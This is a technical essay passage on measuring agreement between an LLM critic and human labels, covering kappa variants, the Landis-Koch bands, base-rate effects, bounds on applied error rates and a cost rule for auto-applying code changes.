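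Cohen's kappa gives each rater a separate pass rate. This is right for comparing a critic with labels, because one may well be stricter than the other. Scott's pi, an older statistic from 1955, uses the same formula but pools the two pass rates into one. For Critic A, the pooled rate is 81%, so chance agreement is 0.81² + 0.19² = 0.692 and pi is 0.675, the same as kappa to three decimals.

Kappa and pi diverge when one rater blocks more changes than the other. A strict critic that blocked 200 of the 400 changes, including all 80 bad ones, would have a kappa of 0.40 and a pi of 0.34. The choice between them depends on whether chance agreement should be estimated for these two particular raters or for any raters of their kind. Artstein and Poesio argue that it shouldn't depend on the size of the gap. Pi makes sense when a team runs the same critic twice on the same changes to see whether it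 repeats its verdicts, since there is no reason for one run to be stricter than the other.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. Each change is scored by the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters say good and one says bad, one of the three pairs agrees, so the change scores 1/3. The average score over all changes replaces p_o in the formula, and chance agreement is computed from the pass rate pooled across all raters. Because of this pooling, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

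One unusual rater can greatly lower Fleiss' kappa. In Vanbelle and colleagues' example, four obstetricians each call between 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, and a fifth calls 60% abnormal. Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 for all five and 0.74 without the fifth. Conversely, if a team adds its critic to a panel of labellers who agree closely, their agreement with each other can hide the critic's disagreement by keeping the average high. It is better to use Fleiss' kappa for the labellers alone and Cohen's kappa for the critic against the final labels.

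Panel members often miss some items. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item, so people usually drop the incomplete ones. Krippendorff's alpha keeps any item with at least two ratings. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which it also estimates from pooled rates, and makes a small correction for sample size. On complete data, the two statistics are nearly identical.

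Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated the effect of missing ratings. When they deleted half the ratings at random, Fleiss' kappa was about 25% too low in all three scenarios, while Krippendorff's alpha was off by less than 1%. With five raters and half the ratings missing, only about 3 items in 100 still have every rating, so dropping incomplete items discards almost all the data. These results apply to ratings missing at random. If labellers skip the changes they find hard, alpha will also be biased and will overstate their agreement.

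Zapf and colleagues recommend a bootstrap interval for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, because the usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that missed the true value too often. The software's choice of bootstrap also matters. Krippendorff's own procedure doesn't resample whole items, and in a trial with 100 items its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

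### Ordered scores and the trouble with correlation

Some critics grade a change instead of passing or blocking it, for instance by rating its risk as none, minor, serious or critical. Plain kappa treats a "serious" rating against a "critical" one as a complete disagreement, just as it does "none" against "critical". Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, penalizes larger gaps more. Linear weights grow with the number of steps between two ratings, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that number.

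The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. The lecture notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* compare a doctor's and a health visitor's ratings of 366 patients on a four-step scale from poor to excellent. Kappa is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic ones. A team should therefore choose its weights before it sees the data and report them with kappa.

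Weighted kappa is a good summary when every step on the scale means about the same. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for a judge that gives a five-level score. The judge matched the experts' exact level on only 66.7% of items, but its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84 because the weighting penalized most near misses only slightly. For a gate, though, a near miss can change the decision. If the gate applies changes rated "none" or "minor", a serious change wrongly rated "minor" goes into production. The team should convert the ratings to pass or block first and compute plain kappa on those.

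Correlation is a worse choice for scores because it is unaffected by consistent leniency. Suppose an expert scores five changes at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a lenient critic scores them at 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is 1. But if the gate passes every change that scores 8 or more, the critic passes three changes where the expert would pass one, and kappa on the resulting verdicts is only 0.29. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, criticised the same use of correlation in medicine, where researchers used it to decide whether a new instrument could replace an old one.

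A language model's scores can correlate well with human scores and still fail a test of agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 language models scored 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Thirty-six models correlated with the human average at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa, which required a model to agree with the people at least about as well as they agreed with each other.

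Correlation and kappa are usually closer when the verdicts are plain pass-or-block. Critic A's verdicts correlate with the labels at 0.677, almost the same as its kappa, because it passes about the same share of changes as are labelled good. Correlation is also useful for estimating averages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses the squared correlation to work out how much human labelling a judge can save, but the method then uses human labels to correct the average for the judge's bias, and a gate has no average to correct.

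## Reading a kappa value: the Landis-Koch bands and their limits

Critic A's kappa of 0.675 counts as "substantial" agreement on the Landis-Koch scale, which most people use to describe kappa in words. Its confidence interval, 0.58 to 0.77, extends into the "moderate" band below. Landis and Koch introduced these labels in a 1977 statistics paper to discuss a medical example. A team can't tell from either label whether a critic is safe to use in a gate.

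### Where the six bands came from

Landis and Koch (1977) named six ranges of kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect", to keep their wording consistent in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, which presents a general method for analysing disagreement between observers. They demonstrated the method on diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who each sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (kappa 0.21) and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients (kappa 0.30). Both values are "fair" on the scale, although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

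Landis and Koch called their bands "clearly arbitrary" and recommended them only as benchmarks for discussing the example in their paper. They gave no evidence that agreement becomes good enough for any particular purpose at 0.61 or any other cut-off.

Other writers have drawn the lines elsewhere. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, argues that the usual labels are too generous for medicine and that any kappa below 0.60 shows inadequate agreement. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on a laboratory study, lists the stricter bands that McHugh proposed. They begin at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 instead of 0.41, 0.61 and 0.81, but otherwise the two scales line up like this:

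| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | None |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

Critic A's agreement is "substantial" on the Landis-Koch scale and "moderate" on McHugh's stricter one. McHugh's main argument for the stricter labels doesn't work, because she treats a kappa of 0.61 as 61% raw agreement and concludes that almost 40% of the data would be faulty. If Critic A's kappa fell to 0.61 while its chance agreement stayed at 69.2%, its verdicts would still match 88% of the labels, so 12% would be wrong. The better reason for a stricter scale is that errors in a clinical laboratory can harm patients. But the harm varies from one use to another, so the standard should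 too. Bland likewise writes in his textbook that what counts as good agreement depends on what people will do with the assessment.

### The bands as a go/no-go line

Developers have nonetheless turned the lower bound of the "substantial" band into a requirement. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide to testing language-model judges, has experts label 30 to 50 app outputs as pass or fail and then compute the kappa between them. If kappa is below 0.61, the guide attributes this to a vague labelling rule, which the experts must revise until they reach 0.61 before work on the judge continues. If kappa is above 0.80, the guide suggests checking whether the task is too easy.

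The 0.61 applies to the experts. For the judge, the guide sets separate targets for the two kinds of error, depending on which is worse. If the judge screens slogans for toxic language, it should catch every toxic one, even if it also rejects some harmless ones. A team that applies the 0.61 to its critic therefore leaves out the guide's targets for a judge's errors.

A sample this small also leaves it uncertain which band a kappa belongs in. Suppose two experts label 50 outputs, each passing half of them, and get a kappa of 0.61. The 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.83, which covers part of four bands. A pair of experts whose true kappa is only 0.50 would score 0.61 or higher about one time in six. If the experts revise the rule and relabel the same outputs, their kappa will also rise partly because they have just discussed those cases.

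There are still good reasons to have such a threshold. A team that picks a number in advance can't lower its standard to fit a disappointing result, and 0.61 works as well for that purpose as any number near it. Using the same number as everyone else also avoids an argument about where to set it. A handbook from AgreeStat reports that researchers with long experience of kappa have found the scale useful. In Chrome's procedure, a false alarm only means that the experts spend a few more hours on their rule, while a vague rule that goes undetected will spoil every later measurement. The case for the threshold is much weaker for deciding whether to auto-apply changes, because a critic that passes by luck could put bad changes into production.

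Fixing a number in advance works only if the plan also names the statistic. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, used language models to check whether reports on natural disasters contained 15 kinds of information, such as casualty figures and funding. The models marked each kind as absent, partial or present. Before any hand-labelling, the project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 with a person on 100 items, but it did not say which measure of agreement. The scoring code used raw agreement, while some of the project's notes said kappa. Kumar reported both:

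| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.790 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.828 | 0.617 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.856 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.910 | 0.799 |

All four judges met the 0.7 threshold on raw agreement, but only Gemini met it on kappa. The threshold was very low for raw agreement, since 72 of the 100 items had the same correct answer and a judge that always gave that answer would have passed. Gemini's kappa is also uncertain: with 100 items, its interval runs from about 0.67, which is below the threshold, to 0.92. The study's only author labelled the items and had also approved the list of 15 kinds of information, so independent labellers might agree less with the judges.

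A single kappa can also obscure low agreement on part of the test set. Luna's kappa was 0.762 on reports written by professionals and 0.470 on reports written by language models. Similarly, if a critic's test set mixes changes written by people with changes written by agents, the overall kappa could overstate agreement on the agents' changes, which are the only ones the gate would handle.

### When bad changes are rare

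Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the critic. Suppose Critic A moves to a codebase where 5% of changes are bad instead of 20%, and its error rates stay the same. Out of 400 changes, 20 are now bad, and it passes 6 of them (30%). Of the 380 good changes, it blocks 19 (5%). Its verdicts match 375 labels, so raw agreement rises from 90% to 93.75%. But 95% of the labels are now good and the critic passes 91.75% of changes, so chance agreement rises further, to 87.6%. That leaves much less room for agreement beyond chance:

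κ = (0.9375 − 0.8758) / (1 − 0.8758) = 0.50

The same critic has fallen from "substantial" to "moderate" without getting any worse at telling good changes from bad ones. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect, often called the kappa paradox, in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). The table shows Critic A at other base rates.

| Share of changes that are bad | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis-Koch band |
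|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 | Substantial |
| 20% | 90.0% | 0.675 | Substantial |
| 10% | 92.5% | 0.61 | Substantial |
| 5% | 93.75% | 0.50 | Moderate |
| 2% | 94.5% | 0.32 | Fair |
| 1% | 94.75% | 0.20 | Slight |

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out how kappa varies with the base rate when two raters are each equally accurate on both kinds of item and make their mistakes independently. If both do better than guessing, kappa is highest when half the items are of each kind and falls towards zero as either kind becomes rare. Critic A's kappa peaks at a base rate of about 30% instead, because the critic is much better at recognising good changes than bad ones.

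Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Gwet regards it as one, and gives an example in which two raters sort 125 people into "plus" and "minus". Both say "plus" for 118 people, which is 94% agreement, yet kappa is slightly below zero. He expects such raters to count as highly reliable, but they never agreed on a "minus". One rater gave that answer to two people, and the other to five different people. If the first rater were the ground truth and the second a critic, the critic would have passed both bad changes and blocked five good ones, so a kappa near zero is a fair score.

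Vach and Gerke (2023) take the opposite view in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. When nearly all items are of one kind, raters can hardly avoid agreeing, so a given level of raw agreement should earn less credit. Critic A's results partly support them. At a base rate of 20%, 56 of its 72 blocks (78%) are correct. At 5%, only 14 of 33 (42%) are, so an engineer who looks at a blocked change will more often than not find nothing wrong with it. The lower kappa at 5% reflects this loss of precision.

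For a gate that auto-applies changes, though, the passed changes matter more, since they take effect unread. The share of them that are bad falls from 7.3% to 1.6%, even though kappa drops by a quarter. A team that required a kappa of at least 0.61 would reject this critic on the codebase where it lets through fewer bad changes and accept it on the other.

Pursuing a higher kappa can also lead a team to fix the wrong problem. With a base rate of 1%, Critic A could bring its kappa back to 0.61 by cutting its wrongful blocks from 5% of good changes to about 0.6%. Reviewers would have less work, but the critic would still pass every bad change it passed before.

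Feinstein and Cicchetti also pointed out a second oddity, that with the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when raters use the categories at different rates than when they use them at the same rate. Suppose three critics each make 20 mistakes on the same 100 changes, of which 30 are bad. The first blocks 10 good changes and passes 10 bad ones, so it blocks 30 in total, and its kappa is 0.52. The second makes all its mistakes by blocking good changes. It blocks 50 in total, but its kappa is higher, at 0.60, because blocking half the changes lowers the agreement expected by chance. The third makes all its mistakes by passing bad changes, and its kappa is 0.41. This ordering suits a gate because the most cautious critic has the highest kappa. If 70 of the 100 changes were bad, the ordering would reverse, and the critic with only wrongful passes would have the highest kappa.

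Two critics' kappas are therefore comparable only when measured on the same changes, or at least on sets with a similar base rate. For the same reason, if a test set oversamples changes to risky code, its kappa needs to be computed with the sampling weights.

### Why the usual remedies fail for a gate

Some researchers replace kappa with a version that ignores how common each answer is. This version, prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK), sets chance agreement at one half for any two-way decision, so the formula becomes twice the raw agreement minus one. Gwet's paper shows that Holley and Guilford had already published the same formula in 1964 as the G-index. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine*, a study of neck examinations, describes PABAK as the more robust measure and uses the same scale for both versions of kappa, one that closely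 follows the Landis-Koch bands.

On the codebase with 5% bad changes, PABAK gives Critic A 2 × 0.9375 − 1 = 0.875. A critic that passes every change matches 95% of the labels, so its PABAK is higher, at 0.90. Both values fall in the "almost perfect" band. PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it has the same fault that kappa was invented to correct.

Gwet's AC1 coefficient is a more elaborate alternative. He assumes that raters agree by luck only when at least one is guessing, and that nobody guesses on every item. Guessing can't be observed, so he estimates it from how evenly the raters use the two answers. If *p* is the average of their pass rates, the estimated chance that a guess is involved is 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1 when they pass half the items and close to 0 when they pass nearly all. A guess produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The rest of the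 formula is the same as for kappa.

When 5% of changes are bad, Critic A and the labels have an average pass rate of 93.4%. Chance agreement is 0.124, so AC1 is (0.9375 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.124) = 0.93. The critic that passes everything has an AC1 of 0.95.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A, 20% bad | 90% | 0.675 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Always pass, 20% bad | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
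| Critic A, 5% bad | 93.75% | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Always pass, 5% bad | 95% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The estimate of guessing is flawed because it treats raters who give nearly every item the same answer as sure of their answers. Two experienced doctors looking for a rare disease may be sure, but a critic that never blocks a change would be treated the same way even if it hadn't read the code.

Vach and Gerke found the same weakness more generally. AC1 can be close to 1 when two raters' answers are unrelated, whereas kappa is always zero in that case. They also show that AC1 can be high when the raters agree as little as their rates of "yes" answers allow. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items, they must agree on at least 80%. At that minimum, where they never both say "no", AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. They conclude that nobody should apply the Landis-Koch bands to AC1. *Some common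 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning, although it counts AC1's lower sensitivity to rare conditions as an advantage.

Researchers have applied the bands to AC1 anyway. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two statistics on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses showed "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. The paper favours AC1 because it stays closer to the percentage agreement, which clinicians find reassuring, but that closeness is the problem with using AC1 to evaluate a critic.

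It is better to keep ordinary kappa and report it with the base rate, the false-pass rate and the good-pass rate. Neither pass rate shifts when bad changes become rarer, as long as the changes are no harder to judge. McHugh also advises reporting raw agreement beside kappa, but describes a case where the two numbers weren't enough. A machine and human inspectors agreed on 94.2% of blood samples when looking for visible abnormalities, but their kappa was only 0.555. A laboratory director couldn't tell from those figures whether most patients were getting correct results, and would need to know how many abnormal samples the machine had missed.

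### The same judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how much a judge's band can depend on the test. The study collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 language models from nine providers. The models picked the better of two answers, which is a different task from passing or blocking a single change. The comparisons came from three benchmarks: 2,391 from MT-Bench, labelled with experts' preferences; 350 from JudgeBench, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer was objectively correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

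Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. These five judges show how differently individual models fared:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
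| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

Llama looks about as good as Claude Opus on MT-Bench, where it ranks fifth of the 21, but it ranks twentieth on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is probably the closest of the three benchmarks to a gate's work, because a code change that drops invoices is objectively wrong. Still, a published kappa from any of them is a poor substitute for testing the critic on the team's own changes. The researchers switched off or limited some models' reasoning, so a critic that reasons at length might do better.

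The study also compared judges with themselves. Sixteen or more of the models judged the same pairs of answers three to five times, and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and the second-strongest position bias. These judges repeated their verdicts partly because they were responding to the order of the answers, which stayed the same between repeats.

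A critic that reads one change at a time can't favour one of two answers, but it can be just as consistently wrong. If it passes the invoice edit once, it may well pass it every time. Chrome's guide requires no variation across repeated runs, and a critic that passes every change meets that requirement. Repeated runs can reveal unstable verdicts, but they can't show that stable ones are right.

Norman and colleagues draw a striking conclusion from the MT-Bench results, which is that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of only about 0.48. They explain the gap by chance agreement, which they put at about one third because the labels allow three answers (first, second or tie) in roughly equal numbers. But a chance level of one third would give a much higher kappa:

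(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

An agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement is 71%, which is impossible with three equally common answers. The two figures most likely cover different comparisons. The paper's agreement figure excludes every comparison that the human labeller called a tie, while its kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement over all the comparisons is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies that the judge matched the human label on about 65% of them. Of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48, about 20 would then come from including the ties and about 17 from correcting for chance.

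The other benchmarks fit this explanation. RewardBench has no ties among its labels, and its correct answers are split evenly between the two positions, so chance agreement should be about one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 95.6% should then give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. The paper is right that raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, but its figure of 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench greatly overstates the effect of chance. A team can easily make the same mistake with a critic. If the labelling form has an "either is defensible" option, the team has to compute raw agreement and kappa on the same changes and treat those answers the same way in both.

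### People's agreement with each other as a yardstick

If no fixed band suits every task, a team can compare the critic with people doing the same job, as Han and colleagues did in their kappa-based test of model judges. Three people scored each answer against a reference answer, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.801. The researchers called a judge "human-like" if the average of its kappas with the three people was within one standard deviation of that figure. Twenty-three models met this standard and four exceeded it, with kappas between 0.804 and 0.813. The cut-off is another convention, and the standard deviation came from only three pairs of people. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 models would have qualified instead of 27.

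A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other because the people make mistakes. Suppose half of all changes are bad and each labeller gets 10% of them wrong, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree on 82% of changes, for a kappa of 0.64, while a perfect critic agrees with each labeller on 90%, for a kappa of 0.80. A critic that only reaches 0.64 is about as accurate as one labeller. Han and colleagues warn that unusually high agreement could also mean that a judge oversimplifies.

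A judge that is human-like on one task isn't necessarily human-like on another, either. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa of any judge in that study, 0.813, but in Norman and colleagues' experiment it had the lowest on JudgeBench, 0.271. Checking an answer against a reference is much easier than working out which of two answers is correct, and a critic usually has no reference version of the change.

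The comparison between the critic and human labellers also has to use the same kind of labels. Suppose the two people who labelled Critic A's 400 changes each called 20% of them bad and agreed on 376 before anyone settled their disputes. Their kappa would be 0.81, above the critic's 0.675. But the critic's figure comes from the final labels, which a third person had corrected and which contain fewer mistakes than either labeller's own. The team should also compute the critic's kappa with each labeller separately. If the final labels favour the critic, the true gap between it and the labellers is wider than the difference between 0.81 and 0.675.

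The Landis-Koch bands are least useful when human labellers often disagree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) studied whether chatbots give up a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o judged whether each chatbot had given way by comparing its answers before and after the challenge. On 152 items, the judge agreed with a human label 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.514. Two people labelled 30 of the items and agreed with each other on only 70%, with a kappa of 0.395. On those 30 items, the judge's kappa with the people was between 0.405 and 0.469.

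This judge passes when compared with people. Au and Noronha infer that most of the disagreement comes from borderline cases rather than a fault in the judge. That is plausible, because most mismatches on their three-level scale were between neighbouring levels. But with only 30 items, the interval for the people's kappa runs from about 0.06 to 0.73, so the data can't show whether the judge is better or worse than a person.

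More labels would narrow the interval but wouldn't resolve the disagreement between labellers. If two people applying the same rule disagree on three items in ten, many of the "correct" answers depend on who did the labelling. A critic could match those labels as well as any person does and still pass many changes that would be judged bad under a more careful rule. That may be tolerable in a study of chatbots' average behaviour, but a gate would apply changes based on a standard that the team's own experts don't share. The team therefore has to fix the rule first, as Chrome's guide recommends, and then measure the critic.

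## Working out how many bad changes would be applied

Two critics with similar kappas can make very different mistakes, so a team can't use kappa to work out how many bad changes a gate would apply. Suppose the team tests a second critic, Critic B, on the same 400 changes.

| | Good changes | Bad changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic B passes | 284 | 4 | 288 |
| Critic B blocks | 36 | 76 | 112 |
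| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Critics A and B each make 40 mistakes, so each agrees with the labels on 90% of changes. Their kappas, 0.675 for A and 0.728 for B, are both "substantial" on the Landis-Koch scale. But 24 of A's mistakes are bad changes that it passed, compared with only 4 of B's. If a gate auto-applied every change that its critic passed, the applied error rate (the share of applied changes that are bad) would be 7.3% with A (24 of 328) and 1.4% with B (4 of 288).

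### From test results to an applied error rate

The 7.3% and 1.4% hold only where a fifth of changes are bad, as in the test. For any other codebase, the team needs a formula. Call the base rate π, the false-pass rate f and the good-pass rate g. A share π of all candidate changes are bad and the critic passes f of those, so bad changes that pass make up πf of the total. Good changes that pass make up (1 − π)g. The applied error rate is the bad part of everything that passes:

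applied error rate = πf / (πf + (1 − π)g)

Suppose 5% of proposed changes are bad. Critic A approves 30% of bad changes (f = 0.30) and 95% of good ones (g = 0.95), so its applied error rate, the share of applied changes that are bad, is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.9025) = 1.6%. Critic B approves 5% of bad changes (f = 0.05) and 88.75% of good ones (g = 0.8875), so its applied error rate is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.8431) = 0.3%.

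| | A, 20% bad | B, 20% bad | A, 5% bad | B, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.675 | 0.728 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Applied error rate | 7.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Bad changes applied, per 1,000 candidates | 60 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Changes sent to people, per 1,000 candidates | 180 | 280 | 83 | 154 |

Kappa and the applied error rate both fall when bad changes become rarer, and B's kappa falls further than A's. On the codebase with 5% bad changes, a team choosing the critic with the higher kappa would therefore pick A, which applies six times as many bad changes as B. But reviewers would have less work with A, because they would see about 83 of every 1,000 changes instead of 154.

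A critic multiplies the odds that a change is bad by f/g, whatever the base rate, so its own contribution is easier to see in odds. Critic A cuts the odds by a factor of about 3, and Critic B by a factor of about 18.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider figures like the applied error rate more relevant to medical decisions than figures like f. The applied error rate is conditional on the verdict, which is available when the gate decides, whereas f is conditional on the true outcome, which nobody knows at that point.

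The filter with the highest kappa may still not be good enough to deploy. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared three ways of using language models to screen conference submissions. Direct rating had the highest kappa when its threshold was set to match the base rate, but at a fixed threshold of 6 it caught only 0.5% of the papers it should have rejected. Another method wrongly filtered out 74.9% of the strong papers. The study recommends none of the three for deployment.

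The formula also needs the base rate of the changes the gate will handle, which may differ from the test set's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that recovers it from the critic's pass rate:

π = (g − share of changes passed) / (g − f)

If Critic B passes 84.6% of the changes in a new codebase, the estimated base rate of bad changes is (0.8875 − 0.846) / 0.8375, or about 5%. This estimate needs no new labels, but it is imprecise. With B's error rates measured on 400 changes and its pass rate on 1,000, their variance formula gives a 95% interval from about 0% to 10%. If the team instead labelled 200 randomly chosen changes from the new codebase and found 10 bad ones, the interval would be about 2.4% to 9%.

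Both calculations assume that f and g stay the same when the base rate changes. That assumption is doubtful if the base rate fell because the coding agent improved, since its remaining faults may be harder to spot. If B's false-pass rate doubled to 10%, its applied error rate at a 5% base rate would also roughly double, to 0.6%.

### How high the true rate could be

Critic B's 1.4% rests on only four bad changes, and another sample might have contained eight, so the team needs an upper bound on the error rate. With the exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, the upper bound is the error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, sets out the calculation for tests of nuclear weapons, where samples are small and failures are rare.

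Critic B passed 288 changes, and four were bad. If 3.15% of the changes it passes were bad, a sample of that size would contain four or fewer bad ones 5% of the time, so 3.15% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For Critic A, which passed 328 changes, 24 of them bad, the upper bound is 10.1%.

The familiar method of adding a multiple of the standard error gives B a bound of 2.5%, which is too low. It fails when a sample contains no bad changes, because the standard error and the bound are then both zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that these intervals miss the true value too often even with 100 items. They prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. For B, Wilson's method gives 3.1%, so the choice hardly matters here. For a gate, a bound that is slightly too high is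 also safer than one that is slightly too low.

When a sample of passed changes contains no bad ones, its size sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that n passed changes would all be good would be 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 passed changes with no bad ones show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who report no complications estimate the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For 300 passed changes with no bad ones, that gives 1%.

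A good critic can easily fail such a test. If B's true applied error rate is 0.3%, the chance of finding no bad change among 299 is only 41%. A team can allow for a few bad changes by planning a larger sample:

| Bad changes found | Passed changes needed to show a rate below 5% | Passed changes needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to choose its row before it starts. If it plans for 299, finds one bad change and then extends the sample to 473, it has given the critic two chances to succeed, and the confidence falls below 95%. Only changes the critic passed count towards these totals, so at B's pass rate of 72%, the team must label about 415 changes to get 299. The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent, so a sample with many near-copies of one edit provides less evidence than its size suggests.

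These bounds apply at the sample's base rate. For a codebase with 5% bad changes, the team can use an upper bound on f in the formula. B passed 4 of 80 bad changes, so the upper bound on its false-pass rate is 11.1%, which gives an upper bound of about 0.65% on its applied error rate. For A, the upper bound on the applied error rate is about 2.1%. These two applied error bounds leave out the smaller uncertainty in g and any uncertainty in the base rate.

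### Setting the limit from costs

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the cost of a bad change and the cost of a review. Let p be the applied error rate, C the average cost of a bad change, R the cost of one review, and m the share of bad changes that reviewers would miss anyway. If the gate applies a passed change unread, the expected loss is p × C. If a person reviews it first, the team pays R and still loses p × m × C on average. Auto-applying is cheaper if:

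p × C × (1 − m) < R

Suppose a bad change costs $2,000, reviewers miss 40% of bad changes, and a review costs $15 (ten minutes at $90 an hour). The limit on p is then 15 / (2,000 × 0.6) = 1.25%, so it is worth reviewing up to 79 good changes for each bad one.

On the codebase where 5% of changes are bad, Critic B qualifies even at its upper bound of 0.65%, but Critic A, at 1.6%, does not. Where 20% of changes are bad, neither qualifies, though B's 1.4% is just over the limit. With these costs, B would qualify wherever fewer than about 18% of changes are bad, and A only below about 4%.

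For every 1,000 changes at a 5% base rate, B saves 846 reviews, worth about $12,700, but the bad changes it lets through cost an extra $3,000, so the team gains $9,700 compared with reviewing everything. A saves $13,800 in reviews, but the bad changes it lets through cost an extra $18,000, so the team loses $4,200.

This is a version of Chow's rule, from 1970, for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that, under this rule, the classifier should decide a case only if its probability of error is lower than the cost of declining, with the cost of an error set to 1. Chow applied the rule to each case, but p is an average over everything the critic passes. Suppose 10% of the changes that B passes touch payments, and 2% of those are bad, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The average is still about 0.3%, but the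 payment changes are over the limit and should go to a person.

### Where the cost rule can mislead

Estimates of R vary widely, depending on whose time they include. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 3.2 hours of reviewing a week for developers at Google and a self-reported 6.4 hours for open-source developers. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average change at Google also takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. Adding that hour would raise R to $105 and the limit to 8.75%, so Critic A would qualify even where 20% of changes are bad.

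Most of that hour probably shouldn't count. Authors spend part of it improving the change, which is valuable in itself, and a change written by an agent may take a person much less time. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team, so skipping one is less beneficial than it appears. But delaying an urgent fix can do far more harm than using ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

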